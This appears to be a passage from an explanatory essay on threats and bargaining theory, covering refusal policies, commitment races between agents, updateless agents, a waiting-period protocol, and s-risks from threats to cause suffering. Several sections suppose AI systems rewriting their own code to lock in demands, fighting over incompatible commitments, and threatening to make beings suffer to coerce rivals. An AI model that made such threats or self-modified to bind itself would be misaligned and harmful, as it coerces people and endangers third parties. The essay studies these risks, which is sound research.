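### Threateners who don't respond

Bob's policy won't deter some sources of harm, however well he announces it. A driver swerves when a boulder rolls into the road because refusing to swerve would not lead to fewer boulders. The same goes for a charging animal that can't form expectations about how drivers behave.

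This gives Alice a reason to become more like a boulder. She could build a machine that makes the demand and carries out the threat without checking Bob's policy, or send an employee who has no authority to change the terms. Firms sometimes handle complaints this way, through staff who can only refuse them. One answer is that Bob should consider who would collect the 40, not just the machine or employee he is facing. If Alice built the machine because she expected people like Bob to pay, a known policy of not paying would have given her a reason not to build it. On this answer, Bob should refuse to swerve for a boulder that somebody pushed to make him swerve, though he should still swerve for one that fell naturally.

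The distinction is sound in principle, but it requires Bob to know where the boulder came from and Alice to have considered his policy before she acted. If she built the machine because she misjudged his policy, his refusal comes too late to deter her.

When Bob can't tell which kind of threatener he faces, partial refusal has a modest advantage. Suppose he thinks that 43 per cent of possible threateners would threaten him whatever he did, while the rest can predict him accurately. He loses 40 on average if he always pays and 43 if he never pays. Paying just under one time in five deters the same people as never paying, and reduces his average loss to about 38. Once the share of unresponsive threateners passes 45 per cent, he does better to pay every time.

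### The same argument from Alice's side

The case for refusal assumes that Bob fixes his policy and Alice adapts to it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why Alice should be the one to adapt. Bob uses an unresponsive strategy, one that does not change with what the other party does or has committed to, because Alice could take advantage of him if he adapted to her. Alice has the same reason to use one. If she commits to threatening Bob whatever his policy is, and to carrying out the threat if he doesn't pay, his best response is to pay.

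The table shows their payoffs when they choose their commitments without seeing each other's, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob commits to refusing | Bob stays willing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice commits to threatening** | −10, −100 | 40, −40 |
| **Alice leaves Bob alone** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria. In one, Alice leaves Bob alone and he would refuse if threatened. In the other, she threatens him and he pays. If Alice's choice is already fixed, Bob never gains from a policy of refusing. He gets 0 with or without the policy if she leaves him alone, and loses 60 more by refusing than by paying if she threatens him. The policy can therefore help him only by influencing her choice. Alice's commitment likewise benefits her only if Bob pays, so she will think it worth making if she believes there is more than a one in five chance that he is willing to. If she would lose only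 1 by carrying out the threat, the chance need only be above one in 41.

DiGiovanni mainly criticizes the advice to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He sees two ways this could fully solve the problem. Nearly all capable agents might adopt the same rule, or the other side might choose its policy in response to yours. He doubts the first because agents that agree on an ideal theory of decision can still differ in what they notice, how they model a situation and what they expect of strangers. How well a bargaining method works also depends on the opponent, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. They may also have to bargain over something important before they are very capable. He doubts the second because, if you have refused to let your policy depend on the other side's, you can't be very confident that they will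 let theirs depend on yours.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post wrote that one agent might read another's source code, see that it will reject a high demand, and therefore ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that the agent making the high demand can likewise hope that the other agent will read its code and give in.

Making both parties updateless doesn't solve the problem. DiGiovanni argues that if each tries to keep its bargaining power by ignoring what it knows about the other's demand, they are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once. Each does what looked best given its starting beliefs, and those beliefs may not match. The pressure to commit before learning what the other has done makes the problem worse.

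He finds a related weakness in an older proposal of Yudkowsky's, which replaces the dice with a series of fallback agreements. Suppose the fair outcome gives each party 100. If they can't agree on what is fair, one offers to accept 98 while the other gets 99, then 96 while the other gets 98, and so on. Each step is worse for both, so nobody profits from claiming too much, and if both parties do this they should reach an agreement without a fight. But an aggressive party may expect its opponent to back down without this procedure and to demand more with it, because a fight is then less likely. In that case, the aggressive party will decline to take part. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but the aggressive party could check that promise only if it knew what the opponent would have demanded without the procedure.

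None of this means that threats will usually succeed. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, but he objects to treating this outcome as guaranteed.

Anyone who expects refusal to prevail has to identify a difference between the target's position and the threatener's, often called a symmetry breaker. One difference is that everyone can refuse threats at once without loss, provided they agree on what counts as a threat, whereas a population in which everyone commits to threatening everyone else would do itself enormous damage. Another is that targets can cooperate. If Alice decides whether to make threats based on how often people pay, then Bob, Carol and Dave each gain when the others refuse. Each may be tempted to leave the refusing to the others, but an agreement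 among them could overcome this. Reputation may also help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that conceding invites further extortion, and that being seen to carry out a threat probably harms the threatener's reputation in most cases, although a member of the mafia may gain respect by it.

Other differences favour Alice. A clash of commitments leaves her 10 worse off and Bob 100 worse off, so she can reasonably take the risk more often. She can also look for targets who seem frightened or badly informed, while Bob's policy has to work against every threatener who finds him. If she carries out a threat, later targets have more reason to believe her. She also has grounds to expect strangers to pay, because other people pay ransoms. Refusal protects Bob only if the considerations in his favour convince Alice that the chance of his paying is below one in five, or below one in 41 if she can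 hurt him at almost no loss to herself.

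## Races to commit first

Alice's commitment to threaten Bob and his commitment to refuse each work only if the other person hasn't already committed. So each gains by committing before learning what the other has committed to, which writers on the subject call a commitment race. If both do this, Alice loses 10 and Bob loses 100. The same thing can happen between people who don't want to threaten anyone and only want a larger share of something they are dividing.

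### Commitments that may fail

Schelling had pointed out that a buyer and a seller who commit to incompatible prices will lose the sale. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, worked out when two rational people would take that risk. In his model, both announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much she would lose by backing down. A politician who has made a public promise, for example, may find that voters hardly care, or that they would never forgive her for breaking it. Each side then either sticks to her demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

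Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model with two possible costs of backing down, either zero or more than the whole pie. Let q be the probability that a bargainer turns out to have the high cost, which means she is stuck with her demand. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10. To keep things simple, suppose also that anyone who can back down for free does so, and that they split the 10 evenly if both do. If each demands 5, each gets 5. If Alice demands 10 instead, she gets 10 when only she is stuck, nothing when both are stuck, and 5 when she can back down. On average she gets

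10q(1 − q) + 5(1 − q).

When q is 30 per cent, this comes to 5.6, so she does better by demanding everything. When q is 60 per cent, it comes to 4.4, and she should stay at 5. The break-even point is q = 1/2, which is also the threshold in Dutta's full analysis. Below it, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Above it, there is still an equilibrium in which the two make incompatible demands and, with probability q², both get nothing.

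In the simpler model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2008), an attempt to commit costs a little and succeeds with a fixed probability q, however much the person demands. Both sides then try to claim everything, even if q is well above 1/2. Suppose again that two uncommitted people would split the 10 evenly. Committing to 5 or less isn't worth the cost, because waiting brings in at least as much, so anyone who commits will demand more than 5. Two demands above 5 always clash. The size of a demand therefore matters only when the other side turns out to be uncommitted, and then a demand for 10 brings in the most.

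Alice then chooses between demanding 10 and waiting. If Bob demands 10 and his attempt to commit succeeds, she gets nothing either way. If his attempt fails, she gets 10 if she is committed and 5 if she isn't. So both should try to commit, as long as they expect to gain more from the attempt than they lose by making it.

If attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, the two clash 64 per cent of the time, and each gets 1.8 on average instead of 5. With a 99 per cent success rate, the two clash 98 per cent of the time. But if attempts never fail, Alice gains nothing by committing against someone who is sure to demand everything, so there are also equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the clash may be unavoidable when people can attempt commitments only before the talks begin and can't be sure of succeeding.

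The result also depends on assuming that a larger demand is no harder to enforce. Suppose backing down would cost Bob 3. If Alice offers him 4, he gains 1 by accepting. If she demands more and offers him only 1, he loses 2 by accepting, so he will stick to his own demand. Dutta finds that this effect eliminates disagreement when the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, both sides learn each other's costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede, and either both face the same cost or high costs are likely enough.

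Dutta's example is the activist Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption law in India. Neither Hazare nor the government could know whose side the public would take. Polls and rallies soon showed that he had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way.

With more than two parties, the voting rule can affect whether attempts to commit lead to wasteful conflict. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each party can declare that it will reject any proposal that gives it less than some minimum, and the declaration binds it with a fixed probability. There is always an equilibrium with wasteful conflict if everyone has to agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. A likely reason is that a majority can leave out whoever demands too much.

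### Two AI systems that each lock in 60 per cent

AI systems might be able to commit more firmly than people can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an essay from 2026, divides bargaining between AI systems over a resource into two phases. In the first, each system can make binding commitments, learn about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways. The second phase starts once each knows exactly which bargaining procedure the other has committed to. If the procedures lead to compatible demands, the systems divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it had planned for that case, which may be to fight.

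Suppose Alice and Bob are two such systems and the resource is worth 100. Each can lock in a demand for 40 or 60 before it can verify what the other has done. They split anything left over equally, and if they fight, each ends up with 10.

| | Bob locks in 40 | Bob locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice locks in 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Alice locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will lock in 40, she expects 50 from locking in 60 and 48 from locking in 40. She expects only 46 from demanding half, since that too would clash with a demand for 60. If Bob thinks the same about her, they both lock in 60, and by the time they can verify each other's commitments, it is too late to change them. Each gets 10. Either would have taken 40 if they had known what the other was doing. Both calculated correctly but were too confident that the other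 would be cautious.

In the equilibrium where both systems choose at random, each locks in 60 a quarter of the time, so they fight in one of every sixteen meetings on average. But the essay doesn't assume that the systems will reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. Two systems as confident as Alice will fight every time they meet.

Alice could wait until she can verify Bob's commitment, but if Bob knows she is waiting, he will lock in 60 and leave her with 40. She might instead avoid learning anything about him until she has committed. His commitment then can't influence hers, so he has less reason to make an aggressive one. This is risky, because Bob might do the same.

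### Kokotajlo's argument

The name "commitment race" became common after *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gave a general argument that such clashes could be disastrous. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and wasn't certain that the problem was big.

His argument starts with agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat unless it expects the damage to its reputation to be worse than the threatened harm. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. Repeated dealings don't necessarily prevent this, because a repeated game can have many equilibria, and an early commitment can determine which one the agents play.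 So each agent has a reason to commit early, before it has learned or thought as much as it would like. If two agents commit without knowing about each other, they can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

For Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on the order in which agents learn things, not on clock time. Suppose Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard from her. Her commitment didn't influence him, so she wasn't first in this sense. Now suppose that on Monday she correctly predicts what he will commit to on Tuesday, and gives in to it. Bob was then first, although he acted later. Thinking carefully about another agent can therefore put Alice at a disadvantage if she discovers a commitment and yields to it. Kokotajlo was especially worried about agents that never communicate but can predict each other's reasoning in detail. They can't bluff, and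 he thought they would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking any further.

In his most concrete example, two AI systems think about this problem and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The two sides might be fighting over very little, as in the earlier tariff negotiation. Suppose the European Union has committed to Nash's tariff of 0.33, and the candidate country to the higher Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff of 0.38. Each counts the other's opening demand as bullying, although the two demands are only 0.05 apart. If they had adopted each other's rules, each would have asked for less than the other was willing to give. The danger comes from each side adopting the standard that favours it,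 even if it believes that standard is fair.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that they would also have a reason to wait and learn more, but that the pressure to commit would still make them act sooner than is good for them collectively. They might then be less wise than people expect when it matters most.

### Commitments with conditions and escape clauses

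If a rigid commitment is dangerous, an agent could make a conditional one, whose content depends on what the other agent has committed to. This works well in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two programs that can read each other's code can each follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise betray". As DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, players in the prisoner's dilemma agree on which outcome they should aim for. But in the 60/60 case, the players agree only that fighting is bad, and each wants to get the 60.

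*A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes a simple conditional program. If Alice's program can prove that Bob's would eventually accept her demands, it demands everything. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50 and fights if they disagree. This program can avoid fighting a copy of itself, but it still fights a program that insists on 60. Alice could instead instruct her program to yield to anyone who committed first. That would prevent many fights, but it would also reward her opponents for committing before her.

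Another possibility is an escape clause that cancels both commitments if they are incompatible. Suppose Alice and Bob can then renegotiate and end up with 30 each after losses from the delay, instead of the 10 each would get from fighting. Because a clash is now less harmful, locking in 60 is worthwhile if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to lock in 40, down from 75 per cent without the clause.

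| When both demand 60 | How often each demands 60 | How often they clash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight and get 10 each | 25% | 1 in 16 | 47.5 |
| They renegotiate and get 30 each | 50% | 1 in 4 | 45 |

These figures are for the equilibrium in which both choose at random. Each clash does less damage, but clashes are four times as common, and both sides are worse off on average. The clause is worse still for Alice if she is the only one who has it, because Bob can lock in 60 knowing that she will back down. An escape clause helps if the parties would have made the same demands without it. Later work on safe Pareto improvements looks for ways to renegotiate that don't encourage higher demands.

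### Updateless agents

An updateless agent doesn't need to rush to commit before receiving bad news, because it follows the policy that looked best before the news arrived. If Bob commits to 60, an updateless Alice can respond as though she were still deciding how to influence him. But Kokotajlo observed that becoming updateless is itself like making many commitments at once, so agents may race to do that instead. DiGiovanni argued that two updateless agents still face a game of Chicken.

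More generally, bargaining power trades off against using information. By ignoring what she learns about Bob, Alice keeps him from exploiting her, but she depends entirely on what she believed when she fixed her policy. Those early beliefs will leave out a great deal, particularly about other agents, who may be as complicated as she is. A policy that looked best in advance may therefore do badly against an opponent she had never imagined.

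She could instead learn everything she can about Bob and rely on partial refusal. In the 60/60 case, if she gives in at most 80 per cent of the time, he averages no more than 50, which is what he would get from an even split. But he might have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from his own, in which case her refusals could start the fight she was trying to prevent.

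A 2023 proposal called open-minded updatelessness addresses the problem of poor early beliefs. The agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to, but still ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position. Suppose the European Union insisted on Nash's rule only because it had never heard of any other. If the Union were open-minded in this sense, it could respond to learning of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as if it had known about that rule from the beginning.

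DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent commitments that are simply foolish. But it wouldn't help if the Union knew both rules from the start and insisted on Nash's because it expected the candidate country to give in. He also doubts that other agents would readily believe an agent was updateless. Using new information makes sense in most decisions, so an agent that normally does so may have trouble proving that it would ignore some of it when the stakes are high.

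### A compulsory waiting period

The boomerang protocol would slow the race down by making every commitment provisional for a fixed waiting period. Everyone must trust a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or a powerful international body, to record when each commitment was published. During the waiting period, each party submits a sealed decision to confirm or cancel its commitment. The party whose waiting period ends later may make its decision depend on the other's.

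Suppose two drivers in Chicken lose 100 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her message. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a sealed decision to cancel his commitment unless Alice cancels hers. Alice confirms her commitment, so Bob's is cancelled and he swerves.

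Both drivers can do better under an additional rule that lets Alice make her decision depend on a later promise by Bob. He offers to stop, publicly admit that she is braver and pay her 1. If she accepts, she gains 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20. They made their first commitments in a rush, but the waiting period gave them time to find this better deal.

The protocol still gives an advantage to whoever publishes first. It is meant to leave only one race, at the start, so that speed doesn't matter afterwards. Bob may still go straight if he wants other drivers to think he is ruthless. Sealing the decisions also doesn't completely stop the parties from revealing them early, since Alice could announce hers and pay a reliable agent to submit exactly what she announced.

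The hardest part is probably getting everyone to use the system. An agent that can bind itself more quickly somewhere else has good reason to do so, particularly if it already has an advantage. The protocol also records when agents publish their commitments, but Kokotajlo's argument depends on when they learn of each other's. The protocol can't help two agents that predict each other's commitments without joining the same system.

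### The claim that superintelligences could solve it easily

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs), agents far more intelligent than people, would be under no real pressure to commit quickly. It considered agents that are too far apart to communicate but can learn about each other through detailed simulations. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, choose a commitment and only then look at what the other has done. Since neither looks before committing, neither can be influenced by the other's threats, and both have reason to choose something close to an even split.

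They might still miss slightly, so the author added a system of graduated punishment. Suppose two agents divide a pie of 100 and each demands 51. Each first destroys whatever the other has above 49. It then destroys another 0.5 for every 1 by which its own share falls short of 51. If x is what each ends up with,

x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. They lose 6 between them, not the whole pie. By the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60 would end up with 20 each.

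The second part of the punishment discourages excessive demands. Without it, an agent that demanded 70 and met one that demanded 51 would still keep 49, the most it could have had against that opponent, so it might as well demand 70 in case the opponent turns out to be weak. The second part leaves it with 28 instead.

Within days, the author had qualified the claim twice. On 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. The update on 16 April described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Alice refuses to give in, except to an agent that committed to an aggressive demand without anticipating this exception. The exception saves her from fights with agents she couldn't have deterred, and it doesn't seem to encourage others to commit aggressively. But if agents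 like Alice make the exception, other agents gain by committing aggressively without anticipating it, and the race may start again.

A commenter on the post replied that agents would eventually adapt. If many apparently innocent aggressors turned out to have been created by someone hoping to profit, others would grow suspicious of all such aggressors and stop yielding to them. The post's author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was less certain that races would end that way. In a 2026 comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, the author still recommended graduated punishment but no longer believed the rest of the 2025 post.

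The 2026 essay describes options besides committing at once or giving in. An agent can make a partial commitment early, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest until it knows more. It can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor, or make its final program depend on whether the other agent read that program before committing. But if Alice yields unless Bob read her program first, Bob has a reason not to read it, which is similar to the flaw the 2025 author found. The essay leaves out private information, imperfect credibility and reputation, and its author doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

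### What capable agents would do

Some of these disagreements are about theory. One can prove, for example, that a milder penalty for clashing can lead to more clashes, or that two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can make incompatible demands. Such results hold for any agents that fit the assumptions, but we can't tell from them whether capable AI systems would fit those assumptions.

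Kokotajlo considered the objection that people seldom make serious threats or fight costly battles over them. He replied that an AI system might bind itself just by changing its code, whereas a person can rarely adopt a lifelong commitment at will. Its commitments might also be easier to believe, its threats more devastating and its victims less able to retaliate. He added that people do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no authority to stop them. Another objection was that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but didn't want to rely on it.

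Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs play the ultimatum game with 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most asked for about half. In another version, both could commit at the same time. The proposers had nothing to gain by committing, since they could wait for the responder's commitment and keep the rest, but they committed anyway. Both sides' commitments clustered around an even split. In the later rounds, pairs wasted almost no money, less than when nobody could commit.

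Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. The participants also had an obvious fair division available, and neither had a prior claim to the money. The Union and the candidate country both cared about fairness too, but had different formulas for it. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues. In it, responders made much the same commitments whether or not they could see the proposer's commitment first, so they made little use of a chance to avoid a clash.

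A commenter on DiGiovanni's post asked why people shouldn't leave these problems to future AI systems, which would be better at bargaining theory and would know whom they were dealing with. DiGiovanni agreed that some of the work could wait. But he argued that skill at other problems, including ones where everyone wants the same outcome, doesn't guarantee skill at this one. A system could enter a race before it had thought much about races, or its developers could give it a bad bargaining policy that it couldn't later change. He suggested that developers at least tell their systems to be cautious about such decisions when they can't consult a person.

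## Threats to make others suffer, and the values they target

So far, Alice has threatened Bob with losses of his own. If he cares about other people or animals, she can also threaten to hurt them. Kidnappers do this to parents, who would rather pay a ransom than lose their child.

The game is the same as before, because a utility function covers everything a person has preferences about, including what happens to strangers. Bob's loss of 100 could be a burnt barn or the mistreatment of someone else's animals, as long as he would give up as much to prevent one as the other.

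### Choosing whom to hurt

Suppose Alice could threaten Bob with any one of three actions, each of which would lose her 10 if she carried it out. Bob thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would, so he would pay up to 30 per cent of the harm as he sees it.

| Threatened harm | How much a selfish Bob minds | The most he would pay | How much an altruistic Bob minds | The most he would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
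| Damage his car | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Publish an embarrassing letter | 80 | 24 | 80 | 24 |
| Mistreat a herd of animals | 0 | 0 | 400 | 120 |

Alice chooses the animals because, for the same 10, she can do something Bob minds five times as much as the letter. She has nothing against them. If she and Bob haggle, as they did when his payment rose from 45 to 495, she again gains by finding whatever he minds most. Bob would have been safe from this threat if he were selfish, so his concern for animals has made both him and the animals more likely targets.

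She could also threaten to withhold something good, such as money for an animal sanctuary. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests in a footnote that this generally gives a threatener less leverage than threatening a specific harm, for the same personal sacrifice. That is plausible if making a life very bad is easier than making one equally good, but the footnote gives no evidence for the claim. It also says that the law today protects far less against threats to withhold large benefits than against threats of harm.

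Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that what a threatener threatens depends on what she believes about the target's values. If everyone thinks an altruist is a miser, he is safe from threats against strangers. A miser who is thought to be kind may receive such threats and ignore them because he doesn't care about strangers, who may then suffer. The downsides of a threat for the threatener may also be hidden. According to *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides will seldom know exactly how attractive a threat against one goal is compared with a threat against another.

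### Five kinds of target

| Target | What Alice can threaten | Is there a ceiling on the stakes? | How conceding looks to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely self-interested | His life, health, money and reputation | Usually, since she can hurt only one person | Worthwhile if it costs him less than the risk |
| Altruistic | Anyone's welfare | No, if every extra victim counts equally | A loss for those he could have helped with the money |
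| Suffering-focused | Suffering, whoever experiences it | Usually not | Right only if it reduces suffering overall |
| Altruistic with bounded concern | Anyone's welfare, up to a limit | Yes | Too expensive above a certain price |
| Bound by duties | Whatever he has a duty to protect | It depends on the duty | Often permissible if she wants money, wrong if she wants him to do wrong |

A purely self-interested Bob can ignore the possibility that his payment of 40 will help Alice to threaten Carol next month, but an altruistic Bob has to count it. Suppose he expects his payment to lead to 30 of harm to other people. He then loses 70 instead of 40 by conceding, and his critical risk, the chance of execution above which he concedes, rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Altruism therefore gives others more to threaten, but an altruist may be harder to coerce than a selfish person who faces the same loss.

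DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sets out several views that give special weight to suffering. On some, a large amount of good can make up for a small amount of suffering. On others, severe suffering has lexical priority, meaning that nothing else counts until one has done as much as possible to prevent it. The strictest form of negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. Someone with a lexical view may well refuse a threat to make others suffer, even if there is some chance it will be carried out. They give money and freedom no weight against the victims' pain, but they must also consider the other suffering that the money could prevent and the further threats that paying may encourage.

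Such a view also protects him from some threats. Alice gains no leverage over a strict negative utilitarian by threatening to end a billion happy lives painlessly. DiGiovanni also describes the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable being is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Alice could pressure someone who holds this view by threatening to create miserable beings, but she would get nothing by threatening not to create happy ones.

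Now suppose Bob gives each victim's suffering a weight of 1, but his total concern can't exceed 100. At a 30 per cent chance of execution, he would give up at most 30 to protect 100 victims, and no more than that to protect a million. Alice therefore has no reason to threaten the other 999,900. But Bob will also do no more for a million people endangered by an earthquake than for 100, and if existing suffering already puts him at his limit, he will give up nothing to prevent more. The ceiling limits Alice's threats only if it applies to bad outcomes. DiGiovanni mentions that many people think extra happy lives add less and less value, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the one before. Their concern has a ceiling only for good outcomes.

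If Bob believes he is bound by duties, whether Alice's threat moves him depends largely on what she demands. If she says she will hurt Dave unless Bob gives false evidence against Carol, Bob may answer that lying would be his own wrongdoing, while hurting Dave would be Alice's. If he holds this strictly, the number of people she threatens makes no difference. But many people who believe in duties make an exception when enough lives are at stake, so a large enough threat will move them. If Alice wants only money, Bob probably breaks no duty by paying, and he may have a duty to pay if Dave is his son or his patient.

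### From threats to s-risks

Some researchers think threats of this kind could eventually cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. DiGiovanni uses the standard definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". According to Rozas's (2023) review, Baumann's 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst* defines s-risks by the total suffering in the future, which must be astronomical and unprecedented.

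DiGiovanni divides s-risks into three types by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects, such as the suffering of digital workers who run a civilisation's economy. Natural s-risks occur without anyone's action, for example among wild animals on other planets. Agential s-risks involve suffering that someone intends, perhaps out of sadism, as retribution, or to gain an advantage in a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent s-risks, believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest in expectation. Baumann, writing on the group's blog, calls threats an important form of agential s-risk.

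Threats matter here because they give an indifferent agent a reason to cause suffering. An AI system that cared only about acquiring resources might push people aside or kill them, but it would gain nothing by keeping them in pain. If someone with resources cared about their pain, it could gain something. The argument has four premises:

- Powerful agents may be able to make credible threats.
- They will aim their threats at what their targets value.
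- Some targets will care very strongly about suffering.
- Threateners will carry out some of their threats.

If all four are true, carried-out threats could cause a great deal of suffering, even if threateners spend few resources on them. Factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, causes suffering as a by-product of producing cheap food. A threatener who wanted the target to regret refusing would instead try to cause as much suffering as possible with the resources spent.

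The premise about credible threats rests on abilities that AI systems might have, such as letting others inspect their code or binding their successors. DiGiovanni adds that an AI system with fixed goals would have strong reasons to keep them stable. Agents with these abilities could also sign binding treaties against threats, but they might use the same abilities to make credible threats before they had agreed on a treaty. Once a single power is dominant, it probably has no need to threaten anybody, so the argument is mainly about worlds in which several powerful agents remain.

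The premise that threateners would target suffering looks strongest where attack is difficult and the target's concern is very broad. A powerful agent could instead threaten its rival's factories or territory, and might gain by seizing them, but property is usually where its owner can defend it. A threatener can avoid those defenses if its rival cares about the suffering of any being anywhere, because it can then hurt beings already in its own power.

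Few people today put preventing suffering above everything else, and those people control little. But DiGiovanni points out that many moral views agree that severe suffering is worth preventing, even where they disagree about what is good. A government or an AI system acting for a large population could therefore be a worthwhile target for such threats without having unusual values. However, a target that cares only moderately about suffering would also concede less, so this argument makes it more likely that worthwhile targets exist but lowers the stakes.

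Carrying out such threats wastes resources on both sides, which is the usual reason to doubt that anyone would do it. DiGiovanni accepts that AI systems would have an incentive to avoid conflicts that leave them all worse off, but thinks the known causes of war between rational states would apply to them too. Hidden information and incompatible commitments can both lead agents to carry out threats, as they did for Alice and Bob. Nobody knows how often this would happen between very capable agents.

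Such threats also seem rare. Criminals seldom try to extort money from famine charities by threatening to starve strangers. DiGiovanni lists the lack of direct evidence among the reasons to think s-risks very improbable, along with the fact that most intelligent agents want things other than suffering. Defenders of the argument can explain the rarity by pointing out that hurting strangers is a serious crime, that charities have little money compared with banks, and that kidnappers take relatives because most people would pay far more for a relative than for a stranger. An AI system with its own computers might face no police, and its target might be both rich and impartial. These differences make today's record a poor guide to how often AI systems would make such threats, but they don't show that the threats would be common.

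Someone who gave each of the four premises an even chance and treated them as independent would give the argument a one in sixteen chance of holding. The premises aren't independent, because a world with strong commitment devices would have more credible threats and probably more clashes. Even a one in sixteen chance would matter if the suffering were vast. But the conclusion depends on multiplying a modest probability by an enormous harm, and DiGiovanni sets the condition that the worst cases not be too unlikely to matter in practice.

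### Threats between people with different values

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether people who disagree about morality could share the future in a way that each would find close to ideal. Trade makes this possible when their wishes don't compete. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted if, for example, most people were content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, got all the other galaxies within reach.

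The differences in values that allow trade also make threats possible. Suppose Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. If they could only trade, Alice could sell Bob better treatment of the animals at a low price. If she can make threats, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

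A little execution can undo a lot of trade. Suppose threateners use a fraction f of all resources to carry out threats in the worst way possible, and everyone else uses the rest as well as possible. If a unit of bad weighs w times as much as a unit of good, the value of the future, as a share of its maximum, is

(1 − f) − wf.

This falls to zero when f reaches 1/(1 + w).

| Weight of a bad relative to a good | Value left if 1% of resources go to executed threats | Share of resources that brings the value to zero |
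|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −1% | 0.99% |

*Convergence and Compromise* gives the 1 per cent cases with weights of 1 and 100. Threats on this scale would matter very little to a classical utilitarian, who weighs goods and bads equally, but someone who gives bads 100 times the weight would prefer an empty universe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find that, on views where value has a maximum, much depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose the maximum is 100 and the future contains 10,000 units of good and 500 of bad. If the maximum applies after the bads are subtracted, the net 9,500 is far above it, and the future is as good as it can be. If the maximum applies to the goods alone, they count for only 100. The total is then −400 if the bads have no limit, or 0 if they can't count for more than 100. When the goods are limited separately like this, no amount of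 extra good can make up for the threats that people have carried out.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to people who are willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent the worst threats while remaining stable and acceptable to all sides. Existing law forbids blackmail and lets people out of contracts they signed under duress, but it doesn't cover every threat that could destroy a great deal of value. They take this as a sign that an objective line may be hard to draw. Earlier attempts to define a threat by a baseline had the same problem.

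Most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, so they conclude that society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that without prevention the future could turn out worse than nothing. Both conclusions depend on the size of f, which neither text estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in much depth. They add that little public writing on the subject exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of it could make threats more likely.

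### Simulated hostages

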